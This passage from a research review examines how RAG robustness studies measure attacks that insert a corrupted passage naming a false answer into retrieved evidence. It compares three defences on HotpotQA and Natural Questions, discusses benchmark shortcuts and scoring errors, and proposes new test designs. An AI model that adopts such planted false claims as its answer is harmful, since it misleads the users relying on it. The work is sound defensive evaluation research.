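Several papers reported this problem with HotpotQA in 2019. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) trained a model that read each paragraph separately and took the answer from the most promising one. The model scored 67 F1 in the distractor setting, close to the best systems of the time. It still scored 52 F1 when given only the first five words of each question, counting from the question word.

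People could use shortcuts too. Graduate students answering 200 bridge questions scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 F1 without one of the gold passages. Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 had distractors too weak to offer a believable alternative, 26 contained more detail than the reader needed, 8 were single-hop questions, and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

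The running example is one of the 35 with weak distractors. Only one of its ten paragraphs describes an actress with a government position, so a reader can find the answer without knowing who played Corliss Archer. This shortcut might not work in a search of all Wikipedia, which covers many actresses who held office.

A model using the shortcut needs only the Temple passage, so under attack it has one true passage and one false one to answer from, much as on a single-hop question. The corrupted passage may also break the shortcut by adding a second actress or a second government post to choose from. If accuracy then falls, the reason may be that the shortcut no longer works, not that the attack stopped the model from combining passages.

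Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored every sentence separately. It identified a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for random choice. In a ten-option multiple-choice version, another model reached 68% without reading any passages. The wrong options were random entities and often easy to rule out, but in robustness studies that use multiple choice, a model can seem robust to a corrupted passage because it doesn't need the passages to answer.

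### Early tests with adversarial distractors

Researchers also tried to remove the shortcuts by adding misleading paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. They copied each passage that contained the answer, changed the answer, and replaced the names that linked the passage to the question. For a question about a software company's headquarters, the new paragraph described a different company based in another city. A model that matched only the word "headquartered" now had several possible answers.

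These paragraphs cut one model's exact match from 42% to 27%. Training on similar paragraphs raised it to 38%. Min and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected distractors that fooled their single-paragraph model. Its F1 fell from 67 to 47, then recovered to 60 after retraining, so the new distractors had left other shortcuts in place.

Unlike a corrupted passage, an adversarial distractor leaves the original answer correct. The paragraph about another company is false, but it doesn't contradict anything in the true chain. Doing well on such a test shows that a model can tell similar subjects apart, but not what it will do when two passages disagree about the same subject.

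Large language models use less obvious shortcuts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) replaced HotpotQA's distractors with pairs of invented paragraphs that formed a plausible chain about a slightly different subject. One question asked who remade a 1983 driving game developed by Bally Midway. The invented pair described a 1983 game by Atari and the person who remade it, and GPT-4 answered with that person's name.

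Models' F1 fell by up to 45% in relative terms, although both gold passages were still present and the invented passages rarely contradicted them. Misleading word overlap had much less effect. Some errors in a RAG attack may therefore come from the presence of an extra passage on a similar subject rather than from its false claim. A study could separate the two effects by adding a control passage of similar length and relevance that is compatible with the true answer.

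A correct final answer can also hide a failure earlier in the chain. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) found that leading HotpotQA models often answered the full question correctly but failed its sub-questions. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) tests for disconnected reasoning by withholding one supporting fact at a time. If the model's outputs on these incomplete inputs can be combined into the right result, the model didn't need to connect the facts.

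Using this test, Trivedi and colleagues found that models could reach an answer F1 of 69 on HotpotQA, 63 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 38 on MuSiQue through disconnected reasoning. MuSiQue is therefore the best of the three for testing a chain of evidence, though it still has some shortcuts. Its filter relied on models from around 2021, and newer models may find shortcuts they missed.

### Four answers to each question

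Even with a perfect set of questions, we would still need to decide how to judge a defence. Many studies count the successful attacks that a defence stops. But a defence can also change answers that the attack had left unchanged, so Dahal and Xiong save four answers to each question, using clean retrieval and retrieval with a corrupted passage, each with and without the defence. They keep the question, target answer and model the same.

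| Share of answers matching the target | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | $r_{c0}$ | $r_{c1}$ |
| Corrupted retrieval | $r_{p0}$ | $r_{p1}$ |

A target answer is prevented if it appears under attack without the defence and disappears with it. It is introduced if it appears under attack only when the defence is on. If $P$ and $J$ are the shares of all questions with prevented and introduced targets, the net reduction is

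$$N=P-J=r_{p0}-r_{p1}.$$

The clean-side change, $H=r_{c1}-r_{c0}$, measures how much the defence raises or lowers target matches when there is no attack.

Dahal and Xiong tested three defences in this way. The first, keyword voting, was adapted from RobustRAG. The second, a cautionary prompt, told the model to be careful about unreliable evidence. The third, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. Dahal and Xiong adapted all three to a common system, so the results may differ from those of the original versions.

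The table gives the results for 100 HotpotQA questions with one corrupted passage each, using string matching. The arrows show the change when the defence is switched on.

| Defence | Target matches, clean | Target matches, attacked | Prevented | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword voting | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Cautionary prompt | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | 7 | 19 |
| TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 20 | 20 |

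Without a defence, the target appeared in 60 answers. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of these but added it to 20 of the 40 answers that had not contained it, so the total was still 60. A study that counted only prevented attacks would report that TrustRAG stopped a third of them.

Comparing attacked answers with clean ones can also mislead. The attack added 43 target matches without the defence (60 minus 17) and 31 with TrustRAG (60 minus 29). The attack appears 12 matches weaker with TrustRAG only because TrustRAG produced 12 more target matches on clean retrieval. Dahal and Xiong recommend separately reporting the total under attack, the net reduction and the change on clean retrieval.

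TrustRAG did far better against five corrupted passages per question, where it prevented 65 of the 96 target matches and introduced one, leaving 32. As with the RAGDefender filter, results against several corrupted passages would be a poor predictor of how well the defence handles one.

### Scoring the same answers differently

The zero net reduction depends on string matching, which counts any answer that mentions the target. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the false evidence. Counting only the confirmed changes gives a net reduction of 10.

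They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each saved answer endorsed the target, which changed the ranking of the defences. The table shows how many of 100 answers counted as successful attacks under each rule.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, model judge | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword voting | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
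| Cautionary prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG cut successful attacks on HotpotQA by more than two thirds, as scored by the judge. On Natural Questions, it did slightly worse than keyword voting when scored by string matching but clearly better when scored by the judge. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean questions, so its answers have more room to mention a claim and reject it.

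Keyword voting halved endorsement on Natural Questions but made almost no difference on HotpotQA. One would expect this if voting needs several passages that can each answer the question, though two samples of 100 questions can't establish the cause.

The cautionary prompt made the attack more successful on both benchmarks. On HotpotQA, endorsement rose from 35 to 61, a much larger increase than string matching detected. Dahal and Xiong don't explain why. The general warning may have made the model more doubtful of incomplete evidence, which would favour the one passage that stated a full answer.

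Errors in saving answers can also distort robustness measurements. An early version of the test code made the keyword-voting defence look highly effective because the code saved only the first line of each answer. The target appeared in 23 of the truncated HotpotQA answers, but in 60 once the researchers recovered the full text.

### The judge's limits

A model judge introduces its own errors. Its verdict was uncertain for 9 undefended HotpotQA answers and 10 TrustRAG answers. Even if all 10 uncertain TrustRAG answers endorsed the target and none of the 9 undefended ones did, TrustRAG would still have fewer answers endorsing the target, 21 compared with 35.

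The researchers also labelled 100 answers without knowing which defence had produced them, and deliberately included many difficult cases. When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it matched their label on 64 of 69 answers. If uncertain verdicts count as disagreements, agreement falls to 64 of 95.

The judge was much less reliable at assessing whether answers were correct. It agreed with the researchers on 50 of 68 definite verdicts, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This makes it hard to tell whether a defence preserves accuracy in normal use.

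TrustRAG could be either better or far worse than no defence on the 200 clean HotpotQA questions, because the judge was uncertain about so many answers. It marked 29 of TrustRAG's answers correct and 147 uncertain. Even if every definite verdict was right, TrustRAG's accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%. The undefended system had 87 correct answers and 80 uncertain ones, for a range of 43.5% to 83.5%.

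Exact match wouldn't solve this, since a long answer is scored as wrong even when it contains the right fact. Scoring would be easier if every system gave a short final answer after its explanation. People could then check cases where string matching and the judge disagree.

### Noise in small samples

Many attack studies use 100 questions per benchmark. If an attack succeeds on 60 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is about 50% to 69%. The formula, with observed share $\hat p$, sample size $n$ and $z=1.96$, is

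$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 questions and the same observed rate, the interval narrows to about 57% to 63%. Splitting a small sample by question type produces even wider intervals. About a fifth of HotpotQA's development questions are comparisons, so a sample of 100 would contain roughly 20. If the attack succeeded on 12 of those, the interval would be 39% to 78%.

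Using the same questions with and without a defence removes some of this noise, because only the answers that change affect the difference. An approximate 95% margin for the net reduction is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{P+J-N^2}{n}}.$$

TrustRAG prevented 20 targets and introduced 20, a net reduction of zero with a margin of error of about 12 points. Dahal and Xiong's interval, which also accounts for groups of questions that shared injected passages, runs from −12 to 13 points, so the defence could be useful or harmful. At the same rate of changed answers, reducing the margin to five points would take about 615 questions.

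Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of questions. Dahal and Xiong tested two versions on HotpotQA that changed only how the retriever encoded the passages. TrustRAG prevented about 20 targets in each but introduced only 10 in one and 12 in the other, for net reductions of 11 and 9. The exact balance of 20 prevented and 20 introduced therefore depended partly on the retrieval setting.

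### A better test of a defence

A sound test of the one-passage attack would add exactly one corrupted passage per question and state whether it was in-corpus or in-set. It would also report the passage's position in the model's input, any genuine passage it displaced, and *k*. In-corpus tests should also describe the corpus, since Zhang and colleagues found the same attacks much less successful on their expanded benchmarks than on the originals. Of the five original benchmarks in that study, only HotpotQA is multi-hop.

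The researchers would then need to measure how well the model performs without an attack. Running it with no passages shows which questions it can answer from its training alone, and running it with each gold passage separately shows which ones it can answer without combining passages. Running it with all the gold passages and no others gives a practical upper limit for its score. Even people don't reach 100% on these benchmarks. In tests by Trivedi and colleagues, crowd workers' answers scored 84.5 F1 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue.

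These runs would also identify the questions that the model answers correctly with all the gold passages but incorrectly whenever any one of them is removed. Adding a corrupted passage to those questions tests a chain of evidence much more directly than adding one to a random sample of HotpotQA questions. A model can fail a run by chance, so researchers should repeat the runs before selecting questions. They should also report results for the full sample, because the selected questions may be unusually difficult.

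Results should be reported separately for each question type and hop count, because averages can hide patterns. Kumar reports that on 2WikiMultiHopQA's compositional questions, embedding similarity distinguished gold passages from distractors far better when the gold passages lacked the answer (AUC 0.979) than when they contained it (0.708). On comparison questions, the two AUCs were almost equal. Pooling all question types reversed the order, to 0.788 without the answer and 0.840 with it, so the pooled figures alone would suggest that answer-bearing passages were easier to find.

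Retrieval tends to get worse as hops are added, so studies should also report how many gold passages reached the model. Removal tests like Dahal and Xiong's would then help rule out chance matches and errors caused by a missing gold passage.

The attacks should include some designed by people who know how the defence works. It also helps to count the questions on which at least one attack succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on 20% of questions, with no overlap, a table of averages would show 20% for both, but an attacker able to choose the right attack for each question would succeed on 40%.

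The full version of MuSiQue pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable copy, whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the hops. If researchers added a corrupted passage to the unanswerable copy, the right response would be that the evidence is insufficient. Scoring the two copies together would catch a defence that resists attacks by refusing every question, as well as one that accepts any complete answer it finds.

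### Attacking the same fact in two questions

None of this would show whether the extra hop itself makes a system more vulnerable, because HotpotQA and Natural Questions differ in too many other ways. MuSiQue's sub-questions allow a closer comparison. The following design is a proposal without reported results.

The model would answer two versions of a question from the same passages. One version is the full question, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The other is its last sub-question with the earlier answer filled in, "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" The versions differ only in whether the model must first identify Nujoma. Both have the same correct answer, Hifikepunye Pohamba, so they can share a target answer and a corrupted passage that names a false successor.

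The model would answer each version with and without the corrupted passage. If $r_p$ and $r_c$ are the shares of target answers with and without it, the effect of the extra hop is

$$D=(r_p^{\text{full}}-r_c^{\text{full}})-(r_p^{\text{sub}}-r_c^{\text{sub}}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the attack raises the rate of target answers from 4% to 44% on the sub-questions and from 10% to 58% on the full questions. The increases are 40 and 48 points, so $D$ is 8 points. Comparing only the attacked rates would give 14 points, which includes the extra chance matches on the full questions.

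Comparing the corrupted passage with a second version could test whether a false passage misleads the model more when it answers the full question by itself. The first version would say only that someone else succeeded Nujoma. The second would also identify Nujoma as the first president. If a complete answer is more misleading because it saves the model from combining passages, the added identification should increase errors more on the full question than on the sub-question. The two versions would need to be similar in length and style.

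Researchers could also attack the first hop with a passage that names the wrong first president. Suppose the model then answers the first sub-question correctly 50% of the time, and answers the second correctly 90% of the time when given Nujoma's name. If the steps were independent, its accuracy on the full question would be about 45%. Much lower accuracy would suggest that combining the steps causes additional errors. Higher accuracy could mean that the model detects the inconsistency or takes a shortcut to the final answer.

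The in-set version should come first because it gives both questions the same evidence. An in-corpus version could then measure how much the full question's wording changes retrieval. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) already carries out part of this procedure, without an attacker. It fills earlier answers into MuSiQue's sub-questions and tests models on 512 of these single steps and on all 2,417 answerable development questions.

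That development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions. If the questions were independent, the margins of error for an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would be about 3, 3 and 5 points. They aren't entirely independent, because the same single-hop question can appear in up to 100 longer ones in MuSiQue. The analysis would have to group questions that share a sub-question, which would widen the margins. It would also have to exclude or separately report questions the model can answer from memory, since supplying Nujoma's name might help the model recall his successor without reading any passage.
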